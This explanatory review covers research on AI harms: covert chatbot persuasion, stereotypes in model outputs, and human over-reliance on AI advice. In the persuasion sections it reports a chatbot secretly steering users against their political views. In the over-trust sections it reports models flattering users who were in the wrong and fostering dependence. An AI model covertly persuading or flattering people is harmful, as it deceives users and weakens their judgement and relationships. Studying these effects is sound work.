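Participants in these experiments have agreed to take part and usually read to the end, whereas a campaign first has to find its audience. Suppose that supporters of the invented car ban offer their chatbot to every voter in a city. If 2% open it, half of those stay long enough for the full 9-point effect, and a third of that effect remains on polling day, the average voter will have moved by 0.03 points (9 × 0.02 × 0.5 × ⅓). Opponents of the ban will be campaigning too, and may cancel out this shift.

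*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. The yacht story's influence presumably came more from the politicians who repeated it than from its wording.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how AI persuasion differs between the laboratory and ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants kept an ordinary chatbot, and some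 of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

That single conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), while the eight-week stealth campaign moved it by 0.034. Velez and colleagues estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the stealth campaign by about 1, though the stealth estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

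The stealth message's limited reach explains only part of its weaker effect. Four in ten people in the stealth group never encountered the message, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings for it. Correcting for those people doubles the effect to 0.068, which is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People who did encounter the message also got less of it, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

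The comparison is slightly biased against stealth, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the effect of a passing remark in week two had weeks to fade. Among people who had an opening for the message within a day of the final survey, the corrected effect was 0.14. Fading may explain some of the tenfold difference, but this smaller comparison wasn't randomised and could be misleading.

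Trust in the source is another obstacle. Participants in the stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less convincing when they thought it was politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning beforehand gave some protection. Merely knowing that a machine wrote the argument seems to matter less. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labels saying so haven't been found to make messages less persuasive. People seem to resist a source that they think has a motive, and covert operations hide their motive.

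The stealth experiment imitates a company that secretly steers its own users. An outsider with fake accounts, such as a Russian network, can raise any subject at any time, but readers can scroll past its posts. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the effect of those posts, but it is good evidence that an effect found in a survey chat can be much smaller in everyday life.

### Volume, targeting and long conversations

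Propagandists might make up for weak reach by publishing more. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* notes that Russia's Internet Research Agency needed 400 people to publish almost 1,000 items a week at its peak in 2016. DC Weekly alone averaged roughly 650 articles a week in the period Wack and colleagues studied. But the site published some of those articles before it used AI, because copying other people's articles already took little effort.

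Producing more posts could also make propaganda more persuasive through repetition, since people tend to believe a claim more after seeing it several times. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* discusses how AI could reword one message for many accounts, instead of the identical posts that operators have used until now. Repetition still works only if people see the posts. The Russian agency's material reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, but researchers still disagree about whether it had any effect.

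Experiments have found little or no clear benefit from tailoring persuasive messages to the person. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, giving models information about the person added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In these experiments, researchers varied what the model said to people they had already recruited. An operator could also use personal data to decide whom to contact, such as undecided voters in a close district, and that might help more than improving the wording.

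Long conversations are the most plausible answer because AI has its clearest advantage there, but they are hard to start. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. However, a campaign that texts people doesn't have to wait for them to raise the subject, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already hold two-way text conversations. Nobody knows how many recipients would keep replying for the 14 minutes that was typical in the 2026 experiments. Even a few could matter, because an election can be decided by a fraction of a percentage point.

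### When persuasion is a harm

Changing someone's attitude isn't harmful in itself. The persuasive ability that raised donations to Save the Children could also raise money for a fraud, and *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* tests that ability on anti-smoking messages. A health ministry and a propagandist could both instruct the same model to present a lot of evidence, and could shift people's attitudes by the same number of points. A scheme that classified uses by how persuasive the model was would put both uses in the same category.

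Telling the two uses apart requires knowing what the persuader wanted and what they hid. Checking the text for falsehoods wouldn't reliably work. DC Weekly's rewritten articles generally kept the facts and quotations of the originals and changed the slant, while a well-meant health chatbot instructed to cite as many facts as possible might invent a few.

*Generative Propaganda*, based on interviews in India and Taiwan, reports that Indian political creators often make their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. If DC Weekly had likewise labelled each article as AI-written, its readers still would not have known that a Russian operation ran the site, which was the fact they most needed. Rules that require labels on AI text would therefore do little about this kind of harm unless they also required publishers to reveal who is behind the text.

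A campaign with a good objective can still conceal who is behind it. Suppose a health ministry invents a hundred mothers on social media and has AI write posts in their names about why they vaccinated their children. Although the aim is good and the claims about vaccines are correct, the campaign is an influence operation because it is organised, covert and meant to change what the public does. It may do no harm while it stays secret, but if it is exposed, parents may stop believing both the ministry and real mothers who say the same thing.

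## Experiments on exposure to stereotypes

Someone who asks an image generator for a financial manager usually just wants a picture for a slide, but the picture may change what people believe even though the user, unlike a propagandist, isn't trying to do that. Glickman and Sharot made this request to Stable Diffusion for *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. In the United States, men of all races make up only 44.3% of financial managers.

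A slide like this could harm the women and others it leaves out. It could also harm the person who made it, who may come to think of finance as work for white men, and any applicant that person later judges. Colleagues who see the slide can pick up the same idea without using the system themselves.

This can happen without bad intentions, because the user named only a job and the generator supplied the race and gender. Checking the picture would not help much either, since the problem is the 85% figure, which the user never sees.

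### Audits of what models produce

Researchers look for such patterns by running audits, in which they give a system many prompts and count what comes back. Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025) built *SHADES*, a dataset for audits in 16 languages. Native and fluent speakers wrote down stereotypes they knew, translated them, and marked the regions where people would recognise them. The dataset has 304 stereotypes from 37 regions, along with near-identical sentences that aren't stereotypes, such as "Girls like blue" to compare with "Boys like blue".

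One of their tests measures which version a model treats as more probable:

bias score = (1/|S|) log P(S | B) − (1/|C|) log P(C | B)

B is the opening that both sentences share, S is the rest of the stereotype, and C is the rest of the contrasting sentence. |S| and |C| are the lengths of S and C in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Suppose that after "Nail polish is for", a model gives "girls" a probability of 0.30 and "boys" 0.20, and each word is one token. With natural logarithms, the score is log(0.30) − log(0.20), or about 0.41. The highest average that Mitchell and colleagues report for gender stereotypes is 0.43, for the largest version of Qwen2 on sentences in Chinese about women and girls.

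A positive score can also mean only that a sentence is common. "Boys will be boys" is a well-known saying, so any model that has learned English well should assign it a high probability, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. They also asked chat models directly whether they agreed with the stereotypes, but got no meaningful answers in Arabic, Bengali, Hindi or Marathi. All 13 models they tested are old, so the dataset is now more useful than the scores.

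Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, studied the stereotype that women are younger than men, which they could check against census data. The US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. Yet women appeared younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, and nine language models associated women with youth.

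The researchers then had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. They matched the male and female applicants' names as closely as possible on popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The résumés presented women as 1.6 years younger than men on average, with 0.9 years less relevant experience. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to score the résumés, it gave older applicants higher scores, and age raised men's scores more than women's. Young women, however, scored higher than young men.

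If a woman asks a chatbot to draft her own résumé and doesn't notice the missing experience, she is all three affected parties: the user, a member of the group depicted and the applicant whom an employer will judge. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) had already drawn attention to people in her position. Earlier research had mostly considered fairness to people whom a system evaluates, but chatbot users may write their own résumés more often than they screen other people's. OpenAI varied the user's name and found statistical differences in ChatGPT's answers, though a single user might never notice them. The résumé experiment measured such a gap for one task, using names in the request instead of names that the chatbot had stored. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

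The best evidence on recent models comes from Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*. They asked 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as religion or income, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The model invented everything else. With 79 traits and 36 situations, this produced about 650,000 stories. Other language models then extracted each character's remaining traits.

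The researchers recorded an association between two traits if it was unlikely to be due to chance and had a "lift" of at least 2. Lift is the share of characters with the first trait who also have the second, divided by the share of all characters who have the second. If 10% of all characters worked in finance but 25% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 2.5.

Many associations are harmless, such as old people being retired, so 247 people in the UK rated them. An association counted as harmful if the median rater agreed that it reinforced a harmful stereotype. Each model produced 20 to 45 harmful associations. All 23 models disproportionately put non-binary characters in the arts, and 12 disproportionately put Jewish characters in finance. More capable models did no better. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on a standard multiple-choice test of bias, so a model can recognise stereotypes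 in a test and still use them in stories. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also notes that models can appear unbiased on explicit tests while keeping biased associations.

About half of each model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages, so an audit in English alone would miss many of them. The link between rural life and illiteracy, for example, appeared almost entirely in languages tied to developing countries. The raters may have missed other harmful associations, because nine in ten were white and all lived in the UK, where people may not recognise a stereotype that is familiar in India. Telling a model in the prompt to avoid stereotypes reduced the harmful associations, but asking it for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

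Most of the team work at Giskard AI, which sells AI testing and so has some interest in finding problems, but they have published the stories and ratings for others to check. A more basic limitation is that the count of 45 harmful associations doesn't measure how much harm was done to people, since it doesn't include how many people read such stories or what they thought afterwards. The count also depends on the threshold for lift, and raising it from 2 to 3 would lower the count.

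### How pictures affect the people who see them

Glickman and Sharot tested whether the pictures of financial managers changed people's judgement. They showed participants six faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (white, Asian and black), and asked which person was most likely to be a financial manager. After 100 choices, participants looked at Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for a second and a half, roughly as long as people look at an image on a phone. Then they made another 100 choices. A control group did the same but saw abstract fractal patterns instead of the pictures. The experiment had 100 participants, apparently including the controls.

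| Group | Chose the white man before | Chose the white man after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw AI-generated managers | 32.4% | 38.2% | +5.8 points |
| Saw fractals | 28.4% | 27.3% | −1.1 points |

After seeing the pictures, participants chose white men about 7 points more often. The study had few participants, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 points. A follow-up with a slightly different task gave similar results.

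Showing the control group fractals rules out the possibility that people drift towards white men as they repeat the task, but not the possibility of compliance. Participants who had just seen a series of AI-generated financial managers, labelled as such, might have guessed what the researchers were looking for and chosen accordingly. A control group that saw an equal mix of managers would have been a better test, because it would have had the same hint that the pictures mattered but no reason to favour white men.

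Another of their experiments makes it less likely that compliance explains all such effects. Glickman and Sharot had 120 people estimate what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right, while an algorithm gave its own estimates. One algorithm always guessed too high, and participants' estimates drifted upwards too. They committed to each estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they can't have been copying it. They also underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them. Encouragingly, working with an accurate algorithm made people more accurate.

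Neither experiment shows how long the change lasts. Participants chose faces straight after seeing the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot leave open whether the effect would persist. It may fade, since in experiments on political persuasion most of a chatbot's effect on people's opinions had gone within a month. But people may see a persuasive message only once, while someone who makes slides for a living could see the same sort of manager in generated pictures every week.

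Guilbeault and colleagues ran a larger exposure experiment with 459 Americans, using Google's image search rather than generative AI. Some participants searched for pictures of occupations, uploaded one for each and estimated the average age of people in that job. The control group searched for things like apples and guitars before making the same estimates. Even the control group thought that people in jobs they associated with women were about two years younger than people in jobs they associated with men. The gap was 0.84 years wider among participants who had searched for occupations, when measured between jobs for which they had uploaded a picture of a woman and jobs for which they had uploaded one of a man.

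This experiment is closer to ordinary use because people found the pictures themselves, but that also makes it harder to interpret. Someone who already thought of an occupation as young people's work may have been more inclined to upload a picture of a woman, so the belief may have influenced the choice of picture as well as the reverse.

### Following a biased recommendation

A difference of a few points in who people think looks like a financial manager harms an applicant only if it affects a decision about them. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied such decisions in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asking 528 Americans to choose which applicants to interview for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner.

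In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Four of the résumés belonged to equally qualified men. Two of these men were white, and the other two were both black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified and was included to catch people who weren't paying attention. Anyone who avoided him had to choose either both white men and one of the other two, or one white man and both of the others.

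Participants did the first round without help. In the next three, they saw recommendations that the researchers had written to look like an AI system's. Some were balanced and some favoured one race. The milder bias matched how often three real language models had preferred white applicants when ranking résumés, or reversed that preference. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose more white men than others, based on 1,526 usable rounds.

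| Whom the AI recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white men | 75% | 70% |
| Only white men | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly other men | 25% | 23% |
| Only other men | 9% | 14% |

The first two rows are the controls, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Participants chose fairly evenly with no advice or balanced advice, so the advice must have caused most of the imbalance in the other rows.

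This weakens the case for human review, a popular remedy for AI bias. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject anyone without human review. She also says that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious. But the table shows that participants mostly went along with the AI even when it recommended only white men, which is an obvious bias. Even those who called the recommendations poor were often swayed by them.

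The experiment probably exaggerates how readily an employer would follow such advice. The four qualified applicants were equally good, so participants had no strong reason to overrule the AI and may have used it to break a tie. The AI also probably looked competent because it never recommended the unqualified man. A recruiter might resist more if they had to work with the person hired and saw the AI pass over a better applicant. But real recruiters also work quickly and often have to choose between similar applicants.

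Participants followed the AI's advice about as readily when it was biased against white men as when it favoured them. Participants' racial associations, which the researchers measured with a timed word-and-picture test, didn't help predict their choices, so they seem to have been trusting the advice rather than acting on a stereotype that the AI had reinforced. Taking the association test before choosing seemed to make people about 13% more willing to pick applicants who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

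Neither experiment tested whether seeing stereotyped pictures changes how people later choose between applicants. Glickman and Sharot changed people's judgements with pictures, but didn't ask them to decide anything about a real or imagined applicant. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, imaginary applicants lost interviews, but participants hadn't been shown stereotyped pictures. The round without AI also always came first, so we can't tell whether the AI's advice affected how participants would choose on their own afterwards. Researchers could test for a lasting effect of pictures by showing people images from an image generator over several weeks, waiting a month, and then asking them to choose between applicants without advice.

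### When a depiction is itself a harm

Some researchers would say that this gap doesn't matter for the group depicted, because the depiction already harms it. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) give the most precise version of this view in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. They use a philosophical theory of how people do things by speaking. A person who says "Can you pass the salt?" is making a request, and someone may pass the salt as a result. In the same way, they separate what a system does in producing a sentence from the sentence's effects on the world.

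They define three acts that can cause representational harm:

- Stereotyping treats the members of a group as alike and different from other people, and treats some trait as a sign of who really belongs. Their example is the claim that gay men aren't very masculine.
- Demeaning lowers a group by marking it out as different, without making the trait a test of membership. Calling bisexual people "messed up" does this.
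- Erasure ignores differences that matter to people, as when someone denies that bisexuality exists.

Stereotypes can be flattering. Corvi and colleagues include the "model minority" as a form of stereotyping, the idea that all members of an ethnic group are hard-working and successful. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026), an audit in four languages, tests positive and negative stereotypes separately for a similar reason.

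For Corvi and colleagues, the harm is the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy, an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or resources than others. In their view, this happens as soon as the system produces the output, whether or not anyone changes their beliefs or feels hurt. They contrast this with a taxonomy by Chien and Danks (2024), which locates representational harm in depictions' effects on people's minds, such as how they understand their own identity or how much stress they feel. A stricter view would count only what happens to people later, such as losing a job.

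A good argument against the strict view is that people have an interest in how others depict them, and an insult can wrong someone even if no one who hears it believes it. The strict view would also leave out harm that comes in small amounts from many sources, because a woman who doesn't get an interview can't trace the decision to pictures the recruiter saw over ten years.

But if producing a stereotype is enough to entrench a hierarchy, Le Jeune and colleagues entrenched one whenever a model wrote them a stereotyped story, even though only software processed most of those stories. It makes more sense to call an unread story a hazard. Entrenchment is also a claim about how society changes, which would normally need evidence. Writing it into the definition makes an audit that counts outputs look like a count of harms. A reasonable compromise is to say that a demeaning picture can wrong a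 group once people see it, and to require separate evidence for any claim that it changed how they treat the group.

Corvi and colleagues' definitions also fit individual sentences better than the patterns that audits find. A story about one Jewish banker isn't a claim that Jewish people are all alike, and a picture of one white manager isn't a claim about women. The stereotype exists only across many outputs. Corvi and colleagues accept that their framework covers single outputs, and language rather than images, but think it could be adapted. Until it is, the most careful definition of representational harm doesn't cover the picture of the financial manager.

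### Whether accuracy is a defence

The pictures of financial managers showed far more men than the job has, so a developer can't defend them by saying that its system only reflects the world. That defence also fails for the ages of working women, and Guilbeault and colleagues chose to study age because census records allow this check. In other cases the statistics may support the developer. Le Jeune and colleagues allowed for this by asking raters separately whether an association was harmful and whether it was common in real life. Accuracy isn't a complete defence under Corvi and colleagues' definition, because a trait that most members of a group share can still become a test of who belongs to it.

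Matching real proportions is also difficult. Suppose that 60% of pharmacists are women. A system that always draws the most likely pharmacist will draw a woman every time and leave out the 40% who are men. Drawing women 60% of the time would solve that problem, but the developer would still have to choose which country and year to match. Glickman and Sharot report that about half of financial managers in the United Kingdom are men, a larger share than in the United States.

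Trying to correct a stereotype can distort the facts in the other direction. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (2025) mentions that Google's Gemini drew Nazi soldiers as people of colour. It also mentions "diversity washing", in which pictures make an organisation or profession look more inclusive than it is.

The right proportions depend partly on what the user wants. Someone illustrating a history of the German army or inventing typical customers to test a product needs accuracy. A careers adviser may want pictures of female engineers because there are few, and *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* cites research in which seeing people who defy a stereotype increased others' motivation and confidence. The person making the slide had no view on who should appear in it. For requests like that, a developer could vary the people shown without misleading anyone, because one manager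 on a slide isn't a claim about who works in finance.

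## Experiments on over-trust

Some participants in the hiring experiment called the AI's recommendations poor and still picked the applicants it favoured. Researchers distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, because either can occur without the other. An employee with a deadline may submit an AI answer they doubt, and someone who trusts a chatbot completely may use it only for recipes. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but to measure reliance they have to give people AI answers, including wrong ones, and record which they use.

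### Following wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Researchers can measure over-reliance as the share of an AI's wrong answers that a person follows, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that the person rejects.

Suppose that a trainee accountant has to answer 100 yes-or-no questions about tax, and that an AI gets 80 of them right.

| | AI is right (80 questions) | AI is wrong (20 questions) | All 100 |
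|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee's correct answers alone | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Trainee's correct answers with the AI | 76 | 5 | 81 |

With the AI, she rejects 4 of its 80 right answers, so her under-reliance is 5%. She follows 15 of its 20 wrong ones, so her over-reliance is 75%. Her average has improved a lot, but on the questions the AI gets wrong she does worse than she would have alone. An employer who looked only at the average would miss this, and some clients would have been better off if she had not used the chatbot.

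*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar effect in an experiment on ways of presenting AI advice that was right 75% of the time. With one interface, participants followed 68% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77% and 65%, so the second interface made them more compliant but no better at spotting mistakes. The share of decisions in which they correctly followed or rejected the advice still rose, from about 62% to 67%, because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice.

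### Judging an answer by its explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people spot mistakes in language models' answers. They showed 301 Americans questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They also calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, which users don't normally see.

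Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. The models' internal probabilities were therefore a fairly good guide to which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of this information to readers. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

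Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. This is weaker evidence of over-trust, because the researchers had chosen questions to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, which over-represented difficult ones. Someone who judged the models by everyday experience would have been overconfident on this test.

The participants also had some reason to defer to the model. They gave the same answer as the model in 82% of multiple-choice responses. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A person who knows less than the AI may do best by following it, even though this means repeating its mistakes.

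In medicine the mistakes can cost more. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took questions that patients had posted on a telemedicine site and had GPT-3 answer them. Four doctors rated the answers for accuracy. Members of the public then read a mixture of AI answers and the site's own doctors' answers without knowing who had written which. These ratings come from 96 people:

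| Source of the answer | Readers who called it valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The low-accuracy answers did about as well as the doctors' answers, and the differences between them could be due to chance. However, the "low accuracy" label was broad enough to include an answer that three of the four doctors had marked "maybe" and the fourth had marked accurate. The four doctors also seem to have known that a machine had written the answers. When Shekar and colleagues asked six other doctors to rate AI and human answers without knowing the source, the accuracy ratings did not differ significantly. Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been acceptable. Readers also found the human doctors' answers harder to understand,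 which could have lowered their ratings.

The experiment measured trust and stated intentions, not reliance. Participants imagined themselves as patients, and nobody had to take the medicine. People with a real illness might be more careful, or more eager for an answer.

People can also trust chatbots too little. In the medical trial in *eClinicalMedicine*, people using chatbots identified far fewer conditions than the chatbots did alone. Over-reliance can't explain this gap unless the chatbots became much less accurate in conversation.

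### Learning that a chatbot is unreliable

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people stop following a chatbot that keeps getting things wrong, but only if someone tells them about the mistakes.

In the third of their four experiments, 420 students answered 30 two-option questions about science, probability and logic, then got AI advice on five of them. Some students saw only a one-line recommendation. The others had a conversation of up to five minutes with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. It argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some students, and for the wrong answer in all four with the rest. In the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer, on a question that the student had already got right and felt about 95% sure of. The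 share of students who switched their answer to that question therefore measures over-reliance.

| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance. Without feedback, people who received four bad pieces of advice in a row were not measurably less likely to follow a fifth.

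In an earlier experiment without feedback, 128 students' reliance on AI did not match their trust in it. Students noticed that the AI that had always been wrong made more mistakes than the one that had always been right, but on the last question, which they had felt unsure about, they followed the two almost equally often (89% and 90%).

Few users get the kind of feedback that helped. People mostly ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and the consequences of bad advice may take months to appear, as they did for the man who ate bromide. Even students who got feedback couldn't tell why an AI was unreliable, and thought it about equally likely that the AI was mistaken and that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

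These rates are probably higher than those for ordinary mistakes. GPT-4.5 was told to persuade and allowed to invent facts, whereas a chatbot that has made an error may back down when a user objects. The arguments had a considerable effect, as students adopted the wrong answer 42% of the time after a conversation but only 17% after a one-line recommendation.

### Checking an agent's work

Agents change the user's job from judging an answer to inspecting a finished piece of work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people who knew some Python used a coding agent to write small programs. In a third of the tasks, the researchers planted a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. They warned participants in the instructions that passing those tests didn't guarantee correct code.

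Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but often it was the wrong kind. One program was supposed to total a customer's charges, but a hidden defect made it ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal this. A participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the total wasn't zero. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, so telling people to check the output may do little for those who don't know what to look for.

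People take other shortcuts just as naturally. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users treated fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and in which experienced developers assumed code was correct because it passed its tests.

### A chatbot that takes the user's side

The measures so far need an answer key, which many questions people ask chatbots don't have. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, in advice about personal conflicts. The researchers gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the posters that they weren't at fault in 51% of cases.

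In a live experiment, 800 people then discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. Those who talked to a flattering version were more convinced afterwards that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its competence 8% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for questions like these. In a version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people in all, and again find that flattery made people less willing to make amends.

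The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery alone. The researchers told the other version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and unjustified, so the experiment compared flattery with criticism. Part of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. A group that talked to a neutral chatbot would have shown how much of the gap was due to each.

"Dependence" in the title also refers to a stated intention to return. Companies could use their conversation logs to check whether people actually come back, but not whether coming back does them any good. The main victim may also be a third party rather than the user, such as a friend who never gets an apology because of a conversation they know nothing about.

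### Remedies and their cost in good answers

A warning can make people reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a warning leads the trainee accountant to follow 10 of the AI's 20 wrong answers instead of 15, but also to reject 12 of its 80 right answers instead of 4. Her over-reliance falls from 75% to 50%, but her score drops from 81 to 78. Because this AI is right four times as often as it is wrong, a rise of one percentage point in under-reliance loses her as many answers as a fall of four points in over-reliance gains her. The warning could still be worthwhile if following a wrong answer did far more damage than rejecting a right one.

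Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found this trade-off when they tested three remedies on 400 people. Participants solved logic problems from the American law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes bad. Some saw a disclaimer urging them to verify the advice, some saw the words the model was unsure of highlighted, and some got reasoning from which they had to work out the answer themselves. The remedies reduced over-reliance but generally reduced useful reliance too. Only the disclaimer made people better at choosing when to follow the AI, and only on the logic problems.

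Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from an invented chatbot, with or without explanations and clickable links to sources. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself, so a developer who removes contradictions without correcting the answer could make over-reliance worse.

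Showing how uncertain an AI is can help people decide which answers to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw how uncertain the AI was about each answer reported searching the web for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. There was no significant difference when no uncertainty was shown, or when it was marked on individual words or word fragments.

People who know that an answer is doubtful also don't necessarily know a better one. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin some explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure". In the cases where the wording matched the model's real confidence, participants estimated accuracy better but didn't choose better answers. They lacked the expertise to do much with the warning, whereas a patient who learns that a chatbot is unsure can at least call a doctor.

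The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when correcting took extra work. That suggests making checks easier, though easier checks aren't always more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

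Most of these experiments used puzzles or quiz questions. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) notes that researchers still know little about how or why everyday users check AI output.

### A lawyer, his client and the invented cases

Zachariah Crabill, a lawyer in Colorado Springs, filed a motion that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Li and Bickersteth use the incident in *Existing Risks of Generative AI* to explain how they and their colleagues coded their 499 reports. They record two failures, the model's invention of facts and Crabill's improper use of the model. They count both Crabill and his client as victims. Crabill suffered legal repercussions and damage to his reputation. His client lost the motion, which they class as a harm to human rights and civil liberties.

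As in the New Mexico appeal, both the model and the lawyer failed, but the lawyer seems more to blame. Unlike most participants in these experiments, Crabill had a good way to find out that the answer was wrong, because a lawyer can look up a case by name and discover that it doesn't exist. That is much easier than working out which test will expose a hidden defect in a program, and checking citations is part of a lawyer's job.

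The experiments give little reason to expect that people will reliably catch mistakes on their own, so a company that sells an AI tool to lawyers shouldn't rely on users to prevent errors. The tool could link every citation to the text of the ruling and omit any that it can't link. Citations without a working link may do more harm than good. Crabill's false cases were themselves the sources, and they would have reassured anyone who takes citations as a sign of accuracy.

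Crabill's client, like Sandoval in New Mexico, couldn't use any of these remedies. A judge who spots a false citation protects the other side, but by then the citation has already jeopardized the client's motion. None of the reliance experiments described here measured this kind of harm, because they ended when the participant gave an answer. An over-reliance rate of 50% could lead to a few lost quiz points or a few lost cases, depending on who needed the answer.

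### Whether better models will solve the problem

All the named models in these experiments are now old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such questions. Perhaps over-reliance will stop mattering once models rarely give wrong answers.

A common argument is that people check less when errors are rare. According to *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), research on this began in the Second World War, when sonar operators were missing faint signals from submarines towards the end of their watch. The survey also describes complacency, people's tendency to miss more of a machine's failures as the machine becomes more reliable. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that people get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer.

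Newer experiments had similar results. When students got feedback, an AI with a perfect record led 67% of them to abandon a correct answer, about three times as many as an AI with a terrible record. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly since the failure. The second result is only suggestive because it comes from six people. One person the researchers interviewed said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

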